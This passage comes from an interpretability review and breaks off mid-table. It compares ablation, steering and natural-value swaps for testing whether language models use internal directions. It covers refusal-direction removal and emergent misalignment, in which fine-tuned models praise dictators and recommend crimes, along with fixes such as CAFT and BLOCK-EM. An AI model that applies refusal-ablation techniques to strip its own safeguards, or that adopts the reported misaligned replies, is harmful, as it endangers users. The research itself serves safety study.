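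In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the unedited model abstained on 299 of 400 questions about unknown entities and 120 of 400 about known ones, a difference of 179. Each score is the change in abstentions after an edit, divided by that difference. Installing the unknown-entity value on the known-entity questions raised abstentions from 120 to 280, for a score of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it from the unknown-entity questions lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287, for a score of 12/179, or 0.07.

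### A latent that works when pushed hard

Much of this work re-examines a finding by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They found one SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B that was active mainly on names the model did not recognize, and another mainly on names it did. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction, scaled to about twice the length of the residual stream, made the chat model decline almost every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player.

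Che and Li reproduced the effect on 400 questions about unknown entities, where steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%. But steering pushed the latent's value to about 118, whereas it never exceeded 32 on another 400 questions without steering. When they set the latent near the top of its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% CI −1.2 to 4.2).

Part of this gap comes from the number of tokens edited. The strong steering edited every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, but the natural-value edit changed only the last token of the name. Using the extreme value at that one token raised abstention by 12 points, so the fair comparison is between 12 points and 1.5 points.

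Che and Li suggest that extreme values may affect computations that natural variation in the latent does not. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the latent has a weak effect at every value and varies too little on real inputs to matter much. The natural-range edit moved the latent about a tenth as far from its typical value as the extreme edit did. If the effect were proportional to the distance moved, the natural-range edit would have produced about a tenth of the extreme edit's 12 points, or 1.2, which is close to the 1.5 observed.

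A second experiment tested the known-entity latent using pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, using the common name instead of the rare one raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream at the latent's site from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, which indicates that the latent carried almost none of the relevant information at that site.

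The method can detect an effect within the natural range when there is one. Che and Li set a refusal direction to its average value on prompts that told the model to refuse, and refusals rose by 29 points.

### Enough without being needed

The problem might have been the choice of latents, so Che and Li also tested their known–unknown directions, which are differences in means. For comparison, they tested a set of 147 SAE latents that another group had linked to subject–verb agreement, which determines whether "The nurses" is followed by "is" or "are".

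| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The low scores for the two latents are imprecise. With 148 pairs, the confidence interval for installing the unknown-entity latent is −0.10 to 0.34, so the latent could still account for about a third of the contrast. The differences between installation and removal are much clearer. Llama's interval is 0.84 to 0.95 for installation and 0.02 to 0.12 for removal, while Gemma's is 0.12 to 0.42 for installation and 0.46 to 0.77 for removal.

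These opposite patterns resemble the two circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Llama's results fit a circuit in which either of two signals is enough for abstention, and Gemma's fit one that needs both. Llama's direction is thus a clear example of one that can produce a behavior the model also produces by other means, and its natural value is enough to do so.

The agreement latents pass every test, but the comparison favors them because Che and Li edited them after each of Pythia-70M's six layers and edited each entity feature at only one layer. Editing at more layers doesn't explain the result alone, because random sets of latents with similar activity shifted the model's preference between verb forms by at most 0.65 logits, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. The experiment still doesn't show that a single direction at a single layer would pass.

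The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the model. The scores in the table come from adding the latents' own directions to the residual stream. An alternative method searched for a change that gave the SAE's latents almost exactly the requested values. It came far closer to those values than adding directions did, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's description of it, so an edit that matches the requested latent values more closely can reproduce the behavior less well.

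Copying a direction's value from one input to another can have an unnatural effect even when the value itself is natural. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies directions trained to have a large effect when copied this way. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one such direction just before the output changed the model's answer three times as much as copying the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part contributes 3 and the whole contributes 1, the rest must contribute −2. Training for a large effect therefore selects a part whose effect the rest normally offsets. Training the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead removed most of the excess. Che and Li's entity directions are differences in means, which involve no such training, so this particular bias doesn't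 affect them. It could affect directions found by optimization, including Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal directions.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a more general result under assumptions that they consider realistic. There are only countably many possible prompts, so prompts can produce only countably many activations in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these activations will almost surely not produce another. They conclude that successful steering doesn't show that a prompt could cause the same behavior. However, the theorem concerns exact matches, and a steered activation could be extremely close to one that a prompt produces. By the same reasoning, ablation probably also produces activations that no prompt can, so the result gives little reason to trust either steering or ablation over the other.

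### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

Well before the current work on steering, researchers were separating what a model encodes from what it uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from a model's activations and measuring how much worse the model became at its task. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often the model predicted the correct word.

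A linear probe identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy. Removing that information meant removing 264 directions, which lowered the model's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Another probe identified where phrases began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information meant removing 36 directions, and word-prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered word-prediction accuracy.

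Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries from some middle layers reduced accuracy. A feature can therefore be unnecessary at one layer and useful at another. They caution that their method removes only linear information, and that later layers can sometimes recover what it removes.

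*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) found a similar gap between information and action in three models that steer a simulated robot as it follows a person. A sudden bump rotates the robot so that the person leaves its view, and turning back requires knowing which way the robot rotated. A linear probe could read the direction of rotation from the models' activations. A simple controller given the true direction of rotation found the person again within 20 steps in at least 87% of cases, while the models did so in only 34 to 60%, depending on the model and dataset.

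To find out what controlled the turn, the researchers re-rendered each rotation the opposite way and copied parts of the activations into the original run. Copying the whole activation at the final layer of the decision transferred 63 to 100% of the effect on the turn, while copying only the decoded direction transferred less than 3% at any layer. Erasing the direction from several consecutive layers changed the share of correct turns by at most one percentage point. The models were mostly responding to where the person appeared in the image.

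In three of the nine combinations of model and dataset, even a direction that should have affected the turn had no measurable effect, so those tests are uninformative. In the other six, steering along the decoded direction never strengthened the corrective turn. The direction therefore showed an association but gave no useful control, and a researcher who tested steering first would have had a warning before trying to remove it. Zlotnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the models might still use the rotation in a nonlinear or distributed form.

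Sometimes even the association between a direction and a behavior is an artifact of differences between prompts. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction tracked whether a gain or loss in a betting scenario was final or only on paper. The model wagered 84 Swiss francs more on prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along this direction. Controlling for differences between the prompts reduced the gap to 5 francs, which was not statistically significant. Within matched pairs of prompts, the direction did not predict the wagers.

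Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. Under such pressure, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer in 42% of conversations and Llama-3.2-1B in 43%. They scored each direction by the probability that it would rank a random conversation in which the model gave in above a random one in which it held firm, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

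In a pilot with 52 conversations, a difference-in-means direction scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it, but 0.53 on new questions. With over 1,500 dimensions and so few examples, the method could separate almost any labeling of its own data. In the full experiment, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. The same procedure scored a perfect 1.0 at detecting whether the user had pushed back at all.

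Aamir and Bin Adil planned to try ablation only if a direction passed, so they did not try it. Their result shows only that this method did not find a good capitulation direction, not whether these models use one. The title of *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* suggests that larger models may differ. If the researchers had trusted the pilot's 0.81 and ablated that direction, the ablation would probably have failed, and the failure could have looked like evidence of redundancy or self-repair.

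### Whether weak removal means weak use

If ablating a feature has little effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores the feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, prefers steering to ablation for this reason. In a preliminary check, ablating a single SAE latent rarely changed a behavior already known to be connected to it. The paper attributes this to redundancy across latents and tokens. Steering avoids the problem because it doesn't require finding every copy. But steering shows only that the model can respond to the direction, which isn't enough to predict what deleting it will do.

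Che and Li accept much of the objection. They say that compensation by later layers could make Llama's removal score of 0.07 too low, and that an edit at one token tests only one part of a computation that may span many tokens and layers. In their view, a low score limits the evidence that the model uses the direction but doesn't rule out that use. The rescue test is partly a safeguard, because it can detect redundant features that removal misses.

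Llama's low rescue score of 0.26 is weak evidence against redundancy, because the earlier edit had lowered abstention only from 299 to 249 of the 400 questions and left little to restore. Restoration raised the count to 262, fairly close to the 280 that abstained after installation. In both runs, the direction had its unknown-entity value while other parts of the activation pointed at least partly toward a known entity. The two results therefore agree better than the scores of 0.26 and 0.89 suggest, and redundancy remains a plausible explanation.

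The strongest evidence for the objection comes from the original study of the entity latents, in which Ferrando and colleagues orthogonalized Gemma 2 2B's weights to the unknown-entity latent's direction. The model then declined far fewer questions about unknown entities. Che and Li removed the same latent at one token, which had little effect. Similarly, removing a refusal direction at one site had much less effect than removing it everywhere. Ferrando and colleagues describe random controls for steering but not for orthogonalization, and the effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the result suggests that a direction can matter across the whole network even when removing it at one token changes little.

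This view best explains failures in which researchers choose a direction mainly for its steering effect or remove it at only one place. It is less convincing for Llama 3.3 70B's clarifying questions. Strong steering suppressed all of them, while ablating the direction at every layer removed most but not all. Steering therefore predicted the effect of ablation poorly, but the model evidently depended on something along that direction. The remaining questions need a further explanation.

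## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

All six explanations allow some of the behavior to survive, so measuring it before and after one ablation can't show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ when researchers change the edit or examine what remains after it. The table gives the result to expect if each explanation alone accounted for the surviving behavior. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

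| Explanation | Correct the layer, position and reference point | Ablate nested subspaces | Fit new probes after ablation | Ablate the second route too | Vary the dose | Swap in natural values | Test new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed removal of one direction | Behavior stops | Levels off near zero once the subspace includes the true direction | Linear probe works until researchers correct the edit | No second route exists | Steady fall, to zero at the neutral value | Weak removal at one site, strong across all | Works on every category |
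| Several directions | Part survives | Falls in steps, then levels off | Linear probe works until all the directions are gone | Separate effects roughly add up | Falls only partway | Partial for one direction, strong for all together | Fails where other directions matter |
| Nonlinear encoding | Part survives | Levels off above zero | Linear probe fails, nonlinear probe works | — | — | Weak for one direction, strong for the whole activation | — |
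| Redundant pathways | Survives | Sharp fall when the last copy goes | Linear probe works on the spare route | Joint effect exceeds the sum of separate effects | Little change | Weak removal, strong rescue | — |
| Compensation | Survives | Other directions grow stronger | Signal recovers in later layers | Freezing later components stops the behavior | Later components respond as the signal weakens | Weak removal | — |
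| Direction the model barely uses | Survives | Little change | Linear probe can fail with the behavior intact | Removing the other route alone is enough | Changes only at unnatural values | Weak removal and weak rescue | — |

### The random-subspace control

Every removal test needs a control for general damage. The usual control is to draw k random vectors, make them perpendicular to one another, and project them out at the same layers and positions as the real directions. If this changes the behavior as much as the real edit does, the real edit's effect is not evidence for any of the six explanations.

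In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used iterative nullspace projection to remove information about grammatical relations from BERT. Its word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions, 779, lowered it to 4.7%, so the first drop alone could not show that the grammatical information mattered. Projecting out differences in means took only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for 41 random directions, which showed that the information did matter. When they gave the model the correct grammatical labels back, accuracy recovered to 96.8% after the smaller edit but only 87.1% after the larger one, which had evidently removed other useful information.

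Comparing the removal of probe directions with the removal of random ones is most informative when the number removed is small enough that random removal does little harm. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, *Refit the Probe* reports that removing 32 probe directions eliminated 83% of above-chance accuracy on a bracket task, while removing 32 random ones eliminated 4%. With 100 directions removed, the figures were 93% and 59%.

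Comparing against a single random direction is not enough, because the effects of random directions vary widely. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), steering along a hand-built direction switched a model's answer 48% of the time, while the rates for 20 random directions of the same length ranged from 16% to 58%. A random subspace can also overlap meaningful directions by chance, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found with 12 dimensions, so it may have some effect.

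As with single random directions, ablating the same number of dimensions doesn't necessarily remove the same amount of activation. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, acknowledges this limitation of an otherwise careful control. *Refit the Probe* addresses it by choosing random directions along which activations vary about as much as along the probe's direction. Ablating these directions reduced accuracy by at most 0.4%.

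A stricter control computes a direction in the usual way, but from a contrast that should be irrelevant to the behavior. Foo and Lee did this with eight pairs of harmless prompt groups. Ablating the resulting directions changed the refusal margin by 0.47 on average and 1.89 at most, which was more than random directions did but far less than the change of about 7 from the refusal direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) instead built control directions by randomly reversing the contrast within each pair of examples, but some of them still pointed partly along the real direction, which inflated the control's effect.

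### Correcting the edit

If a behavior survives after researchers widen the edit, use a neutral reference point and compute the direction from more data, it becomes hard to argue that the behavior survived because the removal was flawed. Widening the edit alone made a large difference in Che and Li's refusal experiment.

Other studies confirm that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where to edit. *Refit the Probe* reports that ablation in a fine-tuned 130-million-parameter model lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points at the layer where the probe was most accurate, and by 46.3 points four layers earlier. Jain and colleagues found that removing a persona's subspace disrupted predictions about 80 times as much a few layers after the point where the personas were most distinct.

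A successful correction doesn't rule out redundancy, because a wider edit also removes any copies that share the direction. The wider edit may also do more general damage. If researchers try many layers and reference points, one combination may work by luck, so they should choose the edit using one set of prompts and test it on another.

### Adding directions until the effect levels off

In a nested test, researchers remove increasingly large subspaces, each containing the smaller ones. If the behavior falls in steps and levels off near zero, several directions probably carry it. If it levels off well above zero, either something else carries the remainder or the researchers chose the wrong directions. Foo and Lee removed up to 16 dimensions from the audio input to one model, which changed the refusal margin by less than 2% of the refusal direction's effect. They note that the signal could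 still be nonlinear, spread out or specific to certain positions.

The main confound is loss of coherence. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* reports no results for random subspaces, so Qwen's loss of coherence at three and five directions could be due to which directions were removed or just to how many. Clustering, one of the study's methods, can also produce subspaces that aren't nested, so a larger subspace may lack a direction that a smaller one had.

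### Probing what remains

After ablating a probe's direction, researchers must train a new probe, as in iterative nullspace projection, because the information may still be readable even if the old probe fails. In *Refit the Probe*, a new probe for whether a count was odd or even scored 98.8% after the first probe's direction was ablated, compared with 98.7% before.

If a new linear probe succeeds, the edit left linear information behind, and nonlinear encoding isn't needed to explain why the behavior remains. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, nonlinear encoding becomes plausible. If both fail, another kind of nonlinear probe might still succeed, although three kinds tested in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* differed in accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

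Researchers also need to probe later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes erasing linear information about an object's spatial extent early in the network. After one attention block, a linear probe could read that information nearly as well as without the edit.

A behavior can survive even when a linear probe does little better than guessing. In one training run in *Refit the Probe*, a new linear probe scored only 51.4% on the odd-or-even task after 23 directions were removed, yet the model still solved the task as well as before. The model may have used information that was encoded nonlinearly, or information at another layer or position.

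### Removing the suspected second route

Researchers can ablate two routes separately, then together. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, as in Gong and colleagues' experiment on name movers and their backups, each route was compensating when the other was removed. By contrast, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that interventions on two trait directions closed 54.5% and 21.0% of a behavioral gap separately and 74.9% together. That is almost exactly the sum, which would be unusual if the two directions carried full copies of the same signal.

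However, a threshold can make separate contributions look redundant. Suppose a model's refusal score is the sum of three contributions, 1, 2 and 2, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 2. Removing either 2 leaves a score of 3, so the model still refuses. Removing both leaves 1, so it stops. The contributions simply add, but if researchers measure only the refusal rate, the two larger ones look like backups for each other. Researchers should therefore compare a continuous score as well as the refusal rate.

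Researchers can distinguish compensation from a second route that was already strong enough to produce the behavior by freezing that route at its output from the unedited model, as in the earlier counterweight example.

### Varying the dose

If the behavior changes only when researchers push a direction beyond its natural range, the model probably doesn't use that direction much in normal operation. Changing the strength of the intervention gradually can also help distinguish active repair from released opposition, as in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments.

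Adding too much of a direction can make its effect appear to reverse. Nadaf added a direction associated with emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, to a model without that fine-tuning. When the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation, 45.4% of replies were misaligned. At 50%, only 5.4% were scored as misaligned, because the scoring required coherence and only 4.7% of replies were coherent. Of those coherent replies, 87.4% were misaligned. Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how much performance loss to accept. *How Far Can You Steer?* allows a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on standard benchmarks.

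### Swapping in natural values

Che and Li's removal and rescue tests are the most direct way to find out whether a model uses a direction. If both tests show weak effects, the direction probably matters little at the site tested.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studies a direction for good and bad outcomes in a model that chooses actions. Adding a natural-sized amount of this direction changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while none of eight random directions changed more than 1%. But removing the direction barely narrowed the difference between the model's choices after good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303. After reinforcement learning, removing outcome directions at three layers narrowed that difference by about a fifth, so further training can make a model more dependent on such directions.

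Because these tests need a clear difference to explain, Che and Li ran them only when the behavior was reliably more common on one kind of input than on the other. Their automated judge had a balanced accuracy of 94% when compared with two human annotators on 574 replies.

### Testing new categories of input

Researchers can find a direction using one category of prompts, then test whether removing it stops the behavior in other categories. If the behavior stops only in the original category, the model may use different directions for different categories. Stopping it in the others too would count against this explanation. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), ablating one set of SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of self-referential prompts at 100%. Ablating another set lowered refusals of self-referential prompts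 to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random latents had no effect.

The rates came from a program that matched phrases, which weakens what looks like strong evidence for separate mechanisms. A language model classified the same replies as formal refusals, deflections or neither. On self-referential prompts, ablating the second set of latents reduced formal refusals from 65% to 40% and increased deflections from 35% to 50%. The model still declined in 90% of replies, so ablation had mostly changed how it declined.

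### A hypothetical diagnosis

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 80% of 200 harmful requests. Ablating one direction at every layer lowers the rate to 40%, ablating five lowers it to 38%, and ablating a random five-dimensional subspace leaves it at 79%. After the five-direction ablation, a newly trained linear probe cannot distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than chance, while a nonlinear probe is 90% accurate.

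Removing the first direction eliminates half of the refusals, and removing the other four as well raises that share to only 52.5%. Removing the random subspace eliminates about 1%. If the replies are still coherent, the model clearly depends on the first direction, which counts against the view that it barely uses that direction. The further 2-point drop in the refusal rate could be noise, since the 95% confidence interval around the 40% rate is roughly 33 to 47%. Unless the researchers chose the wrong four, the remaining refusals probably don't depend on more directions of the same kind. Since the linear probe is also at chance, nonlinear encoding best explains the results.

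This explanation is still far from proven, because the nonlinear probe shows only that information about harmfulness remains, not that this information causes the refusals. The probe's accuracy is also impressive only if the test set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, since always guessing "harmful" would score 80% on a set that was 80% harmful.

The linear probe's failure doesn't rule out a flawed edit either. Ablation may have moved harmful and harmless requests to the same value, one that causes later layers to produce refusals. If so, the edited model should also refuse more harmless requests, and using the average for harmless requests as the reference point should reduce refusals of both kinds.

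A second route at another layer or token position could produce the same figures, as could later components compensating for the removal. Researchers could look for a second route by fitting probes at other layers and positions, and test for compensation by freezing the later components. To support nonlinear encoding directly, they would need to erase the nonlinear information and show that refusals fall much further than after a control edit of the same size.

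### When several explanations hold at once

The explanations can all be true at once because they concern different things: how well researchers made the edit, how the model encodes the information, how many routes carry it, and how later layers respond. In the hypothetical model, correcting the reference point might lower refusals from 38% to 30%, and then freezing later components might lower them to 12%. The flawed edit and compensation would each be partly responsible, and the remaining 12% would need another explanation. Making the corrections in the opposite order could change how much is attributed to each.

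Some pairs of explanations remain very hard to separate. Removing extra directions helps eliminate the behavior if the model uses several, but also if the researchers estimated a single direction badly and the extra ones cover what they missed. Computing the directions from many more examples could distinguish these cases, because estimation error should shrink while a real second direction should remain. It is also hard to tell several directions from redundant pathways without restoration tests, or redundancy from compensation without measuring the second route before and after the edit.

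Nadaf took a model that fine-tuning had already made misaligned and removed a subspace while the model was running. This lowered the rate of misaligned replies from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace gave a rate of 28.2%. Nadaf could not determine whether the remaining misaligned replies came through another route or whether the edit was too weak.

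## Removing harmful traits acquired in training

Nadaf tested whether ablation can remove a harmful trait that a model acquired in training, as many safety researchers hope. This use of directional ablation or weight orthogonalization is called directional unlearning. It takes little compute, because a direction in Nadaf's model, Qwen2.5-14B, consists of only 5,120 numbers, while retraining can change billions of weights. It can also be precise, as Arditi and colleagues found with refusal. It is easier to inspect than fine-tuning, because developers can measure which inputs activate the direction, compare it with directions from other models, and check that the edit has brought the projection to zero.

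The evidence that removing a single direction works on harmful traits is weaker than the evidence on refusal. Several of the relevant experiments use steering or intervene during training, instead of projecting a direction out of a finished model.

### Emergent misalignment across datasets

Emergent misalignment is the main test case. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning aligned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. In most of this work, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for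 alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it is also reasonably coherent.

Later that year, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that models trained on different harmful datasets develop similar misalignment directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Deleting one model's direction from another could also suppress misalignment in the second model. If this held generally, developers could make one model misaligned on purpose, compute its direction, and delete that direction from other models without knowing what had gone wrong in their training.

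The similarity may extend to the parts of the model involved. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked the attention heads in each copy by how far each head moved activations along that copy's misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five in all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. Although this edit replaces components rather than deleting a direction, it still left about a quarter to three fifths of the misalignment in place. The test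 used only nine prompts.

Li and colleagues challenged the idea of a shared direction. They trained one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, computed a misalignment direction from each, and ablated the two directions one at a time in the medical copy.

| Direction ablated in the medical copy | Misaligned replies | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.48% | |
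| Its own | 1.30% | 71% |
| From the insecure-code copy | 15.28% | −241% |

Ablating the medical copy's own direction removed most of the behavior, while ablating the insecure-code copy's direction more than tripled it. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.04 across layers, which makes sense of the second ablation's failure to help but not of the increase. The insecure-code direction may have held misalignment back in the medical copy, so that ablating it released the behavior, an effect Ahmad and colleagues describe. The arbitrary zero point that Marshall and colleagues criticized could also be responsible. Using the average activation on aligned replies as the reference point would test the zero-point explanation, and ablating random directions would show how unusual the increase is. The published comparison has only the three conditions in the table.

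The format of the training data seems to matter as much as its content. The medical, financial and sports advice datasets all consist of questions and answers. Li and colleagues confirmed that the medical and financial directions are similar in Olmo, with a cosine of 0.77. But when they rewrote the bad medical advice as code and trained Qwen2.5-32B on it, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. Changing a dataset's format also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The earlier convergence may therefore be real but limited to datasets that have similar formats.

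Nadaf's results suggest that how researchers compute the direction also matters. Nadaf took a model that had not yet had any harmful fine-tuning and ran the same reply through it twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The main directions of difference between the two runs formed a small subspace. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code, and a core shared by all four accounted for 89% of the subspace for code. Prompts may therefore reveal something common to code and advice that directions from fine-tuned models don't capture.

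### Editing a model after training

Removing this subspace from a finished model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment. However, Nadaf edited just three of the model's 48 layers, so later layers could have restored the information.

Editing the weights didn't work either. In one attempt, Nadaf subtracted the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the subspace. This part made up only 0.3% of the update, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment. In another, Nadaf projected the subspace out of weights that write to the residual stream, then added it back to the activations in increasing amounts. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model.

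Even a perfect edit could fail that test. Weight orthogonalization prevents layers from writing along a direction, but later layers can still read it, so adding the direction by hand could restore the behavior. Nadaf also recomputed the subspace in the edited model, which is a more informative check, and found that about 97% of it lay within the directions that the edit was supposed to clear. Full weight orthogonalization would leave nothing along those directions, so this edit must have been incomplete. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a complete edit would do.

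### Features that cause misalignment but don't cure it

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that best cause misalignment also best suppress it. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17 to 35% of replies misaligned. They then selected SAE latents whose activity had changed and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as those for sarcasm or manipulation.

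In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single latent associated with requests for an "evil" assistant raised misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. But a latent's ability to cause misalignment did not predict whether subtracting it would suppress misalignment. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the latent that caused the most misalignment failed to correct the fine-tuned models across the three domains. Another Gemma 2 latent, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1%.

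Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a latent works best when the latent produces misalignment in the same way that the fine-tuning did. Che and Li's tests make the same distinction between a direction that can produce a behavior and one that the model uses. All of these interventions were steering, so they don't show what projecting out the same latents would do.

Fine-tuning had also weakened some latents, including ones for refusal, safety guidance and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening these worked about as well as subtracting harmful ones. In the medical versions of the models, strengthening one such latent lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama, another from 20.7% to 2.5% in Qwen, and a third from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2. If misalignment depends partly on the loss of a protective signal, ablation has an inherent limit, because projecting out a harmful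 direction can't restore that signal. The steering results don't prove that the loss caused the misalignment, since strengthening a protective latent could also counteract misalignment that has another cause.

### Ablation during training

Stopping a model from learning a trait may be easier than removing it afterwards. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Researchers find a subspace that represents the unwanted concept, then fine-tune the model as usual, except that they project this subspace out of the activations at every step. After training, they run the model without the projection.

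The projection also affects how the model learns. Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each activation changes. Suppose the researchers remove a single direction r, so that the rest of the network receives h' = h − r(r·h). If g is the gradient at h', the gradient that reaches h is

g − r(r·g)

With r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as in the earlier examples, and g = (1, 1, 1), the dot product r·g is 1.4, and the gradient that reaches h is (0.16, −0.12, 1). Its component along r is zero. Writing more or less along r at that point can't lower the loss, so training doesn't directly push the model to do so. The model could still acquire the trait, because training could teach it through other directions, and changes learned for other reasons could happen to write along r once the projection stops.

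In Nadaf's experiment, projecting out the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. The persona subspace overlapped with a direction linked to the model's role as an assistant, but removing that overlap before projecting made no difference.

Nadaf also tried a seemingly similar edit, which blocked the weights from changing along the subspace but left the activations alone. This made almost no difference, as misalignment was 26.6% with the edit and 26.7% without it. A possible reason comes from the earlier formula for a layer's output, in which a matrix W writes rᵀWt along r, where t is the block's internal result. Blocking updates along r freezes rᵀW, but training can still change t and so increase how much the model writes along r.

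The successful edit had the serious side effect of reducing the model's score for following its narrow training, such as giving bad advice in the domain it was trained on, from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf measured this on the same alignment scale as broad misalignment, so any edit that made the model more aligned overall would have lowered the score. Because the model lost the narrow behavior too, the experiment can't distinguish between preventing a lesson from spreading and preventing the model from learning it at all.

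Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closer to separating the two. They chose SAE latents that could both cause misalignment in a normal Llama-3.1-8B and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model whenever it pushed these latents further toward misalignment than the original model did. For a latent whose activity rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

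max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original model. If z₀ is 2, a value of 5 costs 9, while a value of 1 costs nothing. The latent can therefore keep its normal value, whereas projection would set the component along its direction to zero on every input.

Across six kinds of harmful training data, the penalty cut broad misalignment by 93%. The model's ability to give the bad advice it was trained on fell by only 4%, and the share of incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that training can separate a narrow lesson from its broad effects, although the method used a penalty rather than a projection. Misalignment could return with longer training.

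CAFT has been less successful on other problems. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines the biases that training on a narrow subject leaves in a model's activations. The researchers used CAFT to project out five directions at the middle layer during fine-tuning. The biases shrank modestly but remained substantial in every model. The researchers edited only one layer, so the result doesn't show whether editing more layers would have worked.

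### Preventative steering and inoculation adapters

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the opposite approach. Researchers compute a direction for the unwanted trait, add it to the activations during fine-tuning, and stop when training ends. The added direction already produces the trait during training, so the model's weights change less to produce it.

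Suppose the model's component along r is 1 before training, and a value of 5 would fit the training data best. The table shows what the model would learn under each method if only this component mattered.

| Edit during training | Value before learning | Change learned | Value after training, edit removed |
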